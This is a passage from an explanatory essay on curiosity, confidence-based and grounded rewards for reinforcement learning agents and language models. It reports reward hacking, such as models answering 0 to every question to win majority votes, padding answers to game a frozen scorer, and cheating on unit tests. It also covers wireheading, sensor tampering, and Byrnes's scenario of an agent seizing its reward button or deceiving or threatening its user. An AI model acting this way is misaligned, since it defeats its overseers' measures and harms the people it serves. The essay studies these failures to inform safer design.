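r = Σ p(θ | o) log₂ [p(θ | o) / p(θ)]

Before looking, the robot should expect a gain of H(O) − H(O | θ), which is how unpredictable the observation is now minus how unpredictable it would still be if the robot knew θ. For the heater, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For the television, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because no fact about the television would help predict the next screen. The robot seeks observations that would distinguish between its hypotheses, much as the idealised knowledge-seeking agent does.

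| Reward | First heater test | Later heater tests | Each look at the television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error with its sign reversed | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Empowerment is a reward for control. It measures how much the agent's choice of action *A* determines the next state S′:

E = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

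The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If heating, venting and waiting lead with certainty to three different temperatures, the robot's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the power fails and the vent sticks, its empowerment is 0. The robot calculates these values from its world model, so the reward is cognitive, though only loosely "epistemic". An agent with this reward tries to stay in states where its actions can lead to many different outcomes.

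A television with random output adds nothing to empowerment, because the screen is just as unpredictable when the robot knows which action it took. A remote control that reliably selects one of 100 channels would add as much as 6.6 bits. A delusion box would add even more for an agent that measures control over its observations, since the box can show any picture on demand.

### The dark room

An agent whose reward is negative prediction error should look for a place where nothing happens. The greenhouse robot could close the blinds, cover its camera and wait. The idealised prediction-seeking agent used a delusion box to make its observations predictable, but a dark room would be enough.

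This puzzle first arose about brains. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that organisms perceive and act to minimize free energy, an upper bound on their surprise. Critics pointed out that animals do not find a dark corner and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the point as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*.

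Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. The variability of the input alone, H(s), is lowest in a dark room, but the average surprise under a model *m*, H(s | m), may be high there. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the stadium empty is surprised, even though an empty stadium is monotonous. Some animals evolved to live in caves and are comfortable in the dark, but an animal whose model predicts a rich environment will leave a dark room.

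The reply works if the robot's model stays fixed. Suppose the model gives darkness a probability of 5 per cent and divides the rest equally among eight daytime views. A dark observation then has a surprisal of 4.3 bits and a daytime view only 3.1, so the robot leaves the dark for the more varied daylight. But suppose instead that the model learns by counting, and that those probabilities come from 100 observations, five of them dark. If someone shuts the robot in the dark for seven steps, it will have counted 12 dark observations and slightly fewer than 12 of each daytime view. Darkness is then the least surprising observation, so a robot that minimises its next surprise will stay.

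The reply therefore holds only if some expectations resist being changed by experience. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark accept this in *Controlled Optimism*. On their account, some predictions about the body's condition have high innate precision, so the brain gives them great weight. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone describe the view as one in which an animal predicts that it will not be hungry, finds that it is, and eats to remove the error.

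Evolution may have given animals such predictions, but a designer would have to write them into a robot. The grower could fix the probability of an in-range reading at 0.9, whatever the robot experiences. The reward log₂ p(o) would then be −0.15 for an in-range reading and −3.3 for an out-of-range reading. This is the physical thermometer reward with different numbers, so the robot would still get the higher reward if sunlight on the thermometer brought the reading into range.

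Thornton makes a similar complaint in the debate. He imagines four camera robots at a football ground, each shown a pink blob. All of them minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities in different ways. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline, and another does nothing. A third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag in a back room. The last recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Thornton argues that if the model can be anything, "reduce surprise" fits almost any behaviour. Friston answers that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that someone must first specify the environment and the period over which to average. In the greenhouse, the grower would specify both, so the goal would come from the grower.

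Another reply appeals to the long run. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent that wants to avoid surprise in future has to explore now, even if this surprises it for a while. They express this with expected free energy, G, which *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) writes in a form that amounts to

−G = expected information gain + E[ln p_C(o)]

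where p_C is the distribution of observations that the agent prefers. Seth and colleagues maintain that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics. Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, came to a less comfortable conclusion. Extending free energy into the future in the most direct way gives no such term, and it appears only because of how researchers define G. On that analysis, the definition itself rewards the agent for learning, so it is no surprise that the agent goes out.

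As an account of human motivation, the long-run reply has other critics. Sun and Firestone (2020) doubt that riding rollercoasters or reading poetry helps anyone predict better, even in the long run. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, finds the proposed solutions either at odds with the evidence or too hard to compute. Seth and colleagues concede that the free-energy principle is a framework and not a testable hypothesis, but think that particular models built on it can be tested. For a designer, the useful part of the exchange is the formula for G, which has a separate term for the agent's preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that without preferences, minimising free energy only fits the agent's beliefs to the causes of its input.

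Rewarding low surprise can still produce useful behaviour where no dark room is available. *SMiRL* (2019) rewards an agent for reaching states that are probable given the states it has already visited. In environments with constant disruptions, the agent has to act to keep its situation steady, and agents with this reward learned complex behaviour. On a gusty spring day, the greenhouse robot would have to use the vent and the heater constantly. But it would maintain whatever temperature it had usually experienced, whether 12 °C or 20 °C. *SMiRL* also reports that behaviour depends strongly on what the designers include in the state, so a robot whose state left out the thermometer reading would have no reason to keep the temperature steady. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), which concerns people's energy use, adds the SMiRL reward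 to a separate reward for the task.

### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues tested the opposite reward, for surprise, on a large scale. They used 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robotics tasks and two mazes. In most tests, curiosity was the agents' only reward. The researchers also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal what the game rewards. In Breakout, for example, giving an agent a point for every step it stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

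Predicting every pixel of the next image worked badly, so the agents predicted a shorter description of it, φ(x), and earned the squared error:

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where xₜ is the current image and *f* is the agent's prediction. In one version, φ was a neural network with random weights that never changed. In another, the network learned features that helped it tell which action the agent had just taken, so φ would favour things the agent could affect.

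The curious agents scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games with the learned features, and in 70 per cent with the random features. An appendix gives slightly lower figures, 71 and 67 per cent, for most of the training period. Random play is a low standard, and the curious agents did worse than that in a few games. More impressively, an agent trained with more computing power discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. without receiving any points for doing so.

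The agents did well in games where seeking novelty also earned points. In Breakout, each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated pattern, and losing returns the player to a wall it has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange novelty so that it leads players through the game. Pong isn't arranged this way, and the curious agent kept the ball in play for longer and longer while its score levelled off. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the game software broke down.

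The researchers saw no sign of the television problem in games, which contain little pure noise, so they put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent still had both its curiosity and its reward for reaching the last room. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Favouring things the agent can affect presumably helped little, because the agent itself changed the channel.

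More training cannot remove the attraction to noise. Even with a perfect model, the expected surprisal of an event is its entropy, so the agent prefers the most random events it can find. A learner too weak to find a pattern will treat the pattern like noise.

### What it takes to ignore noise

In theory, learning progress and information gain avoid rewarding noise because both subtract the part of the surprise that no learning could remove. In practice, an agent has to estimate that part. To calculate information gain exactly, it must keep a probability for every model it considers possible, which is feasible for two states of a heater but not for a neural network that predicts images. Approximations exist, but they take a lot of computation and are hard to scale. A common substitute is to train several networks and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. On pure noise, the networks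 should all settle on the same average prediction, but only after training on plenty of data, and until then the agent is rewarded for observing the noise.

Learning progress is easier to estimate, but it depends on the learner. An agent that improves at something too slowly to notice will give up on it as if it were noise. An agent that measures its error only on what it is currently observing might also forget something while it is elsewhere, then earn the reward again by relearning it. Measuring the error on a fixed set of tests would prevent this, by the same sum that Keramati and Gutkin used for drives.

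Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, estimate learning progress with two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts the error that the first network's previous version would have made. The reward is that predicted error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. They use an expected error because a direct comparison with one old model can be negative even when the agent has learned something. Their proof, whose assumptions include independent Gaussian noise, shows that an idealised version of the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a constant multiple of it. This lower bound does not establish their claim that the reward rises with information gain, since a large reward could still accompany a small gain.

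They tested the method in a simulated car task, dividing its states into 100 bins and measuring the share each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and returned random observations.

| Reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
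| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The reward in the bottom row is close to the one that Burda and colleagues used, and it almost stopped working when noise was added. The lead of learning progress over disagreement is much less certain, because it rests on five runs and the standard deviation for learning progress was 14.6 percentage points. Without noise, four of the six other methods explored more than learning progress did.

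The pattern was similar in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. Without noise, an agent using the best rival method visited 1,276 of them, slightly more than the agent rewarded for learning progress. With noise, the learning-progress agent visited the most places, 1,434 with random pixels on a wall and 1,340 when one action replaced its view with an unrelated photograph. In three Atari games, each played with and without noise, Hou and colleagues report that learning progress scored highest in four of the six comparisons. An agent can therefore use reasonable resources to learn to ignore a television, at least when the noise is as simple as it was here, but it may explore less when there is no television.

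### Knowing about the air and wanting it warm

Like the idealised knowledge-seeker, a robot rewarded for information gain has to stay in contact with the world but has no reason to keep the air in range. It may even prefer to find the air out of range. In the first worked example, where the robot starts out 70 per cent sure that the air is in range, the formula above gives it 0.20 bits for an in-range reading and 0.69 for an out-of-range one. The out-of-range reading earns more than three times as much because the robot expected it less. If the robot had started out only 30 per cent sure, the in-range reading would have earned more.

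If the grower tried to fix this by rewarding the robot only for information about the air temperature, the robot could get worse at its job. This reward would be a simple version of wanting a particular piece of information, which *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* distinguishes from wanting novelty of any kind. If the robot keeps the air so steady that it is 97 per cent sure the air is in range, the expected gain from a thermometer reading is only 0.06 bits. If it lets the air drift until it has no idea whether the air is in range, the expected gain is 0.40 bits, so it would earn the most reward by repeatedly losing track of the temperature and measuring it again.

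So the preference for warm air has to come from a separate reward, and the usual solution is to add the two rewards together. Suppose the robot receives 1 for each step with an in-range reading, plus β for each bit it learns about how the greenhouse works. An experiment that yields 1 bit but puts the air out of range for three steps is then worthwhile only if β is more than 3. Such experiments become rarer over time, because the robot can learn only a limited amount about fixed facts. If it starts with a million equally likely accounts of how the greenhouse works, it can expect to learn roughly 20 bits in total. After that, only the thermometer reward is left. A bonus for prediction error would not fade in this way, so if β were more than 1 and the robot could not watch television and tend the greenhouse at once, it would watch television indefinitely.

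The added preference is still for a thermometer reading, and curiosity may make that weakness easier to exploit. In the earlier calculation about the camera and the box, an agent that ran the test with the sheet of paper lost 0.7 in reward, which it could not recover if few steps were left. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent, the test also brings an expected information gain of 0.08 bits. With β at 10, that gain alone is worth 0.8, which is more than the loss, so the agent would run the test however few steps remained and learn that its reward came from the camera.

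## Language models rewarded for confidence and for checked results

Curiosity gives an agent a reason to seek out what it cannot yet predict, but some recent methods for training language models reward a model for being confident in what it writes. Developers turned to these methods because the usual reward for reasoning requires a known solution or a working test to check each answer. People have to supply most of these solutions and tests, and may have none for problems that nobody has solved.

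### Two ways to score an answer

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary and draws one according to those probabilities, which are its policy. To train it to reason, developers typically have it write several answers to one question and score each answer. A learning algorithm, such as the commonly used GRPO, then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

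In the standard method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an outside check supplies the score. The check might compare the final answer with a known solution, run code against unit tests, or pass a proof to a program that verifies every step. This physical reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

The alternative takes the reward from the model's own probabilities. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty. For an answer of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, it is

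C = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(V · pᵢ(j))

where pᵢ(j) is the probability that the model gives to token *j* at position *i*. C is 0 when the model finds every token equally likely, and it grows as the probability concentrates on a few. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a position where the model is split 50–50 scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51 and a 99–1 split scores 1.61. The score is the same whichever token gets the 99 per cent, so the formula contains nothing about being right.

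A second method has the model vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sample many answers to the same question and find the most common one, a\*. The reward for an answer *a* is then

r(a) = 1 if a = a\*, otherwise 0

Both are epistemic rewards, because they score how confident the model is. They can improve its answers only if it tends to be more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones.

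### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They compared three rewards under the same settings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH500), a test of writing code (LiveCodeBench) and a test of predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O).

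| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Check against known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Vote among the model's answers | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

After training on mathematics, models rewarded for matching known answers did slightly better in mathematics than models rewarded for self-certainty, but worse on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty helped with code because it scores the whole text and not only the final answer. The model rewarded for self-certainty learned to reason at length before it wrote code, even when its instructions left no room for that.

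A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K with self-certainty as its only reward. Before training, it answered chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense, so most of the gain probably came from learning to give a readable answer rather than learning mathematics.

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the questions from the test it would be scored on, without the answers. With voting as the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, and from 46.7 to 83.4 on MATH-500. It fell from 29.1 to 27.7 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different developer, rose from 4.6 to 10.0 on AIME 2024 and from 48.6 to 63.7 on MATH-500. The method did not always help; Mistral-Nemo, for example, fell from 0.8 to 0 on AIME 2024.

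### When the popular answer is wrong

A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people say 10p. Suppose a model answers 10p half the time, 5p 30 per cent of the time, and something else the other 20 per cent. The vote will usually go to 10p, and then every 10p answer earns 1 and every 5p answer earns 0.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens next. If *p* is the share of answers that match the vote, the best the model can do against that reward, with a penalty for moving far from its present behaviour, is to shift the share to

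p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where *k* is larger when the penalty is weaker. In practice, a single update moves only part of the way. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each round of training has the effect of *k* = 2, which doubles the odds of the rewarded answer.

| Round | Vote reward: share saying 10p | Vote reward: share saying 5p | Checked reward: share saying 5p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 30% |
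| 1 | 67% | 20% | 46% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 63% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% | 77% |

The average vote reward rises from 0.50 to 0.89 while accuracy falls from 30 to 7 per cent. After ten rounds, only about one answer in 1,700 is right, so a sample of 64 would probably not include one. If the starting shares of 5p and 10p were swapped, then by the same arithmetic a model that is right half the time would become right 89 per cent of the time.

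He and colleagues prove that if the winning answer never changes and every update raises its share, the model ends up giving that answer every time. They call this sharpening and extend the analysis to the other confidence rewards. Such a reward concentrates probability on the answer that was already most likely, so it helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

Zuo and colleagues had noticed that training could work even when most of the votes were wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote found the right answer to only 37 per cent of the questions, but 92 per cent of the individual rewards matched what a true answer key would have given. They call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them also differed from the wrong answer that had won the vote, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

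This explains the high match but not the improvement. Suppose that of ten answers, two say 10p, one gives the right price of 5p, and the other seven each give a different wrong price. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but training makes only 10p more likely and makes the right answer less likely. The improvement must come either from the questions where the vote was right or from habits that carry over between questions.

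There is some evidence for the second source. On one set of competition problems, the single answers of Zuo and colleagues' model after training were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its votes had been before training. Sharpening each question separately could not produce that gain, because a model that always gave its original most common answer would score no better than the original vote. In a separate study, He and colleagues trained a model on single problems where the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. But those two problems were a favourable choice, because training on them directly had also corrected the model's answers. In that earlier experiment, the model trained on 25 problems one at a time, and its top answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, training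 made its existing top answer more likely.

### Gains that turn into losses

Confidence rewards can stop working when training runs longer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a vote reward on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. With each collection, the model's best score was about double its starting score. With two of them, it matched a model trained with an answer key. With the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, its score peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while the model with the answer key continued to improve.

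The vote reward rose sharply as accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write a string of nearly random tokens and then give the same final answer to almost every question. This policy maximizes the reward, since identical answers always win the vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a clear case in which Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 updates on science problems, gave 0 as its final answer regardless of the question. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0, earning full reward.

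*No Free Lunch* (2025) tested several confidence rewards and found that they matched or beat checked rewards early in training, before performance declined. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little even early on. He et al. summarise one explanation, which is that models improve at first by learning the right answer format, then get worse because training suppresses the less predictable linking words that a chain of reasoning depends on.

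To test whether better settings would prevent the decline, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five confidence rewards, tuning each separately. Nearly every setting they tried eventually led to a decline, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The model failed in different ways under different rewards.

| Reward | How the model failed |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
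| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short |
| Low entropy, averaged over tokens (two versions) | Answers filled up with repetition |

Both of the faster failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so rewarding it favors short answers. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer gets less than 0.0001. Rewarding low average entropy per token favors long, repetitive answers instead. If a hundred tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 repeated tokens that the model can predict perfectly lowers the average to 0.05. This second failure is the dark room problem again, except that the model generates the predictable input itself.

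An experiment by Zhao and colleagues is evidence against always preferring rewards from outside the model. They had a frozen copy of the starting model score the answers for self-certainty, which makes the reward physical. Around the 100th update, the model in training began to end each answer with an extra problem that it had already solved, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model in training did the scoring, which changed as the model learned. Zhao and colleagues concluded that scoring by the current model prevents such exploitation, but longer runs by He and colleagues suggest that it only delays the decline.

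### How far confidence can take a model

How soon a model collapses depends mostly on what it learned beforehand. To measure this, He and colleagues trained seven models on a vote reward and counted the updates until fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards were accurate. Three models lasted between 14 and 22 updates, and the other four between 112 and 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. The count needs no answer key, and it took less than a fifth of the tokens used to train all seven models with one.

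The same 1.7-billion-parameter model did not collapse within 600 updates when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did when trained on 512 or more. He and colleagues think a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour, and they found that its probabilities changed less with small training sets. The method is therefore reasonable for quickly adapting a model to a single test, which is how Zuo and colleagues used it.

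More recent methods try to prevent the vote from settling on a wrong answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors how dominant the leading answer to each question is and how often the lead changes, and intervenes when the right answer seems at risk of disappearing from the sample. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) keeps self-certainty but compares answers at several levels of certainty, uses the comparison selectively, and reports gains over earlier methods of the same kind. But the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that such safeguards still base the reward on the model's own answers, and that agreement is no independent guarantee that an answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses outside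 tools to check the answers before the vote, so a common wrong answer can lose. In the bat-and-ball example, a calculator would show that a 10p ball and a £1.10 bat cost £1.20 together.

He and colleagues also had a model check its own work on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They class this reward as external because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. By the definitions used here, it is cognitive. After about 200 updates the model began to exploit its own checking and the rewards became less accurate, but their accuracy recovered and the model's solutions continued to improve. A model's judgement of its own answer can therefore be a useful reward when it relies on a calculation the model does reliably. The starting model checked reliably with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions, while a version trained to follow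 instructions did so with both.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The main runs in He et al. used models with 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest model in Zuo et al. had 32 billion. A model with better initial beliefs should be able to train on its own confidence for longer, but it would still have no way to detect a mistake it was consistently confident about.

### Random rewards that also work

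He et al. also trained the model on a set of only 32 problems, on which almost every vote was wrong. It still improved on two tests of competition mathematics. Correct votes cannot explain that improvement, which raises the question of how much any of these rewards contributes.

Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that even random rewards can raise a language model's test scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, in their experiments, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the true answers. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

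It is strange that a random reward should do anything at all. If a coin toss decides the reward, a right answer is as likely to earn it as a wrong one, and over many updates the pushes in each direction should roughly cancel. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations:

- The algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability. This limit, called clipping, may stop the pushes from cancelling exactly and favour what the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics.
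- The model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards produced steady gains.
- The effect may depend on how strong the model is. On this account the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family gain too.

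*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the second explanation, proposing that training on false rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards with clipping work mainly by changing the model's entropy, and argues that the paper's training data do not overlap with what the Qwen model had seen.

Memorised tests are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on prompts that asked it to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, but had random tokens in place of the problem. A coin toss set the reward. The model's accuracy on real problems it had not seen rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Random tokens without the instruction gave a sharply different result. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.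 The model can't have learned mathematics from this training, because there were no problems to solve and the reward carried no information. More likely, the training made it use a way of answering that it already had.

A higher score after training on confidence is weak evidence that confidence tracked the truth, because random rewards sometimes raise scores too, though in Zhao and colleagues' comparison they led to collapse. The evidence is especially weak for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that produced Zuo and colleagues' most striking figures and all of Shafayat and colleagues' results. A fair test would also train the same model on random rewards under the same settings, and would use questions written after the model's training data. Checked rewards call for the same caution, since in Shao and colleagues' experiment, training with the answer key raised the score less than 8 points more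 than training with random rewards. The advantage of a check is clearer in long training runs, where the model trained with the answer key kept improving and the one rewarded for votes did not.

### Rewards measured in the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect a new generation of agents to reach superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. Language models get their breadth from human writing and from experts' examples and preferences, but such data cannot easily teach an agent something that people do not know. They therefore propose going much further than answer keys, with agents that act in the world and learn from grounded rewards, which measure the effects of their actions. An agent that helps someone get fit, for example, could learn from the person's resting heart rate instead of an expert's opinion of its advice.

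A single measurement rarely covers everything a person wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a two-level scheme. A reward function selects and combines grounded signals, and the person's goals and feedback determine which signals it uses. The grower might ask for good tomatoes, and the reward function might start with air temperature and the weight of the fruit. If the grower then complained that the tomatoes were watery, the function would count the fruit's weight less and its sugar content more. A small amount of human guidance could direct a great deal of independent learning.

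The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that the proposal doesn't explain which observations should become rewards, which reward should take priority when two conflict, or how later evidence should revise what the agent has already learned.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has replied to Silver and Sutton with a more serious objection. He argues that neither they nor anyone else has described a reward function that would keep a superintelligent agent of this kind from trying to kill its programmers and users. His argument concerns agents that get all or nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning and keep learning as they act, whereas current language models get most of theirs from their initial training on text.

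In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall, so its reward depends on a real event. An agent that can see the button will probably come to want it pressed, and will take control of it if it can. Preventing wireheading would not solve this problem, because the agent can want the button pressed without wanting to short-circuit the wire behind it. The user's feedback in the two-level scheme seems to have the same problem. An agent that wants good feedback could get it by growing better tomatoes, but also by deceiving or threatening the grower.

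A slightly cleverer agent might look past the button to the wire, as Cohen and colleagues' agent looked past the box to the camera. Byrnes argues that knowing about the wire is not enough to make an agent want to use it, because the agent judges the plan by what it values now. A person can likewise understand exactly how cocaine works and still refuse it. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since some very intelligent and ambitious people have good values, and he looks for it in rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking.

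His objection is to what such agents would want, so grounded rewards could still be a way to make them capable. The two-level scheme might also catch ordinary mistakes, such as watery tomatoes, if the grower notices them and the agent lets the grower change the reward.

### How far a unit test reaches

Some of Silver and Sutton's examples of experience are not physical in the everyday sense. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they date the era of experience from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned mathematics by interacting with a formal proof checker. AlphaProof worked entirely on a computer and earned a medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

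Unlike a vote, a proof checker gives a result that does not depend on the model's confidence. He and colleagues stress that the checker remains just as reliable when the model improves. It examines every step of a formal proof, so a false proof fails. But it cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician had in mind. If someone translated the problem badly, a correct proof of the wrong statement would earn full reward.

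Unit tests check less, since they try only some of the inputs a program might receive. A program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs will pass 20 randomly chosen tests about 82 per cent of the time. It therefore earns on average about 82 per cent of a correct program's reward, so training only weakly favours fixing the fault. If whoever wrote the tests misunderstood the task, the reward will favour programs that share the misunderstanding. A more capable model will also be better at finding programs that pass without doing the job, and some models already cheat on their tests.

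Suppose the grower has a language model write the program that controls the greenhouse. A test might feed the program a reading of 25 °C and check that it sends the command to open the vent. This checks the program's behaviour, but the reading comes from a file, and the result would be the same if the vent had rusted shut. To make the reward depend on the air temperature, the grower would have to run the program in the greenhouse and read the thermometer, which can still be wrong on a sunny morning.

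## Rewards computed from beliefs about the world

A robot that knows how sunlight affects its thermometer can see an in-range reading on a cold, bright morning and still conclude that the air is probably cold. The grower might therefore base the reward on the robot's own probability that the air is in range, instead of on the reading. With this belief-based reward, the robot might try to deceive itself into believing the air is warm. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on which beliefs it uses to score its plans.

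### Utility over hidden states

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model. He begins with the example of his dogs, which he could neither see nor hear as he wrote. He was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged from his mental picture of them that they were reasonably happy. When he watches a film, what he sees changes his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one.

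In the formal version, each candidate model is a program *q* that can include chance events. After a history *h*, the agent adopts the program that best combines a good fit with a short description:

q₀ = argmax_q P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

where |q| is the program's length in bits. As q₀ runs, it passes through internal states that the agent never observes directly. Write *z* for one possible sequence of them. The history rarely settles which sequence occurred, so the agent averages over all of them:

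u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z)

Here u(h, z) is the utility if *z* is what really happened. If the utility is 1 when the air is in range and 0 otherwise, the sum equals the probability the robot assigns to the air being in range. The agent needs a model before it can use this formula, so Hibbard gives it a training period with a different utility function that makes it explore. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he suggests using the knowledge-seeking agent's utility for this purpose.

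One of his two worked examples amounts to guessing the position of a hidden switch. The switch moves to a random position every fourth step and stays put in between. At each step the agent guesses where the switch will be at the next step, and it gets a utility of 1 if the guess is right. It can also replace its view of the switch with any picture it likes, which is Hibbard's simple version of the delusion box. An agent that watches the switch can be sure of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of

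(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

Hibbard's agent leaves its view alone because an agent that keeps replacing its view has to guess the state of the switch without seeing it, and averages 0.5. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker chose to replace its view because its utility depended on predicting what it saw, and replacing the view could make that easy. The utility of Hibbard's agent depends on being right about the switch as its model represents it, and a false picture of the switch doesn't help with that.

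Hibbard's general reason why the agent must keep observing is that it must sharpen its probabilities. That is true when the agent earns utility by matching a guess to a hidden state, but the greenhouse reward does not increase with certainty alone. A belief of 0.5 earns 0.5, and learning the truth would earn 1 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 0.5. Observing helps only because the robot can use what it learns to choose its next action. Suppose that waiting keeps good air in range, while heating brings cold air into range but overheats good air. A robot that is 50 per cent sure and acts without looking succeeds half the time. If it reads the thermometer from the earlier example, which gives an in-range reading for 90 per cent of good air and 20 per cent of bad air, it can wait after an in-range reading and heat after an out-of-range one. It then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5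 × 0.8 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 if it jams the thermometer.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need its senses. He thinks this matters little in practice, because no agent can learn to predict the real universe perfectly.

### Pictures taped to the lens

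Everitt and colleagues examine Hibbard's remedy in the half of their reward tampering study that covers the information a reward function receives. Designers always assume some relationship between a sensor's readings and the state of the task. Some variation in that relationship is harmless, as when a robot turns its head, but the agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship outside the range the designers intended. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its satellite receiver report that it has arrived, and then stop driving.

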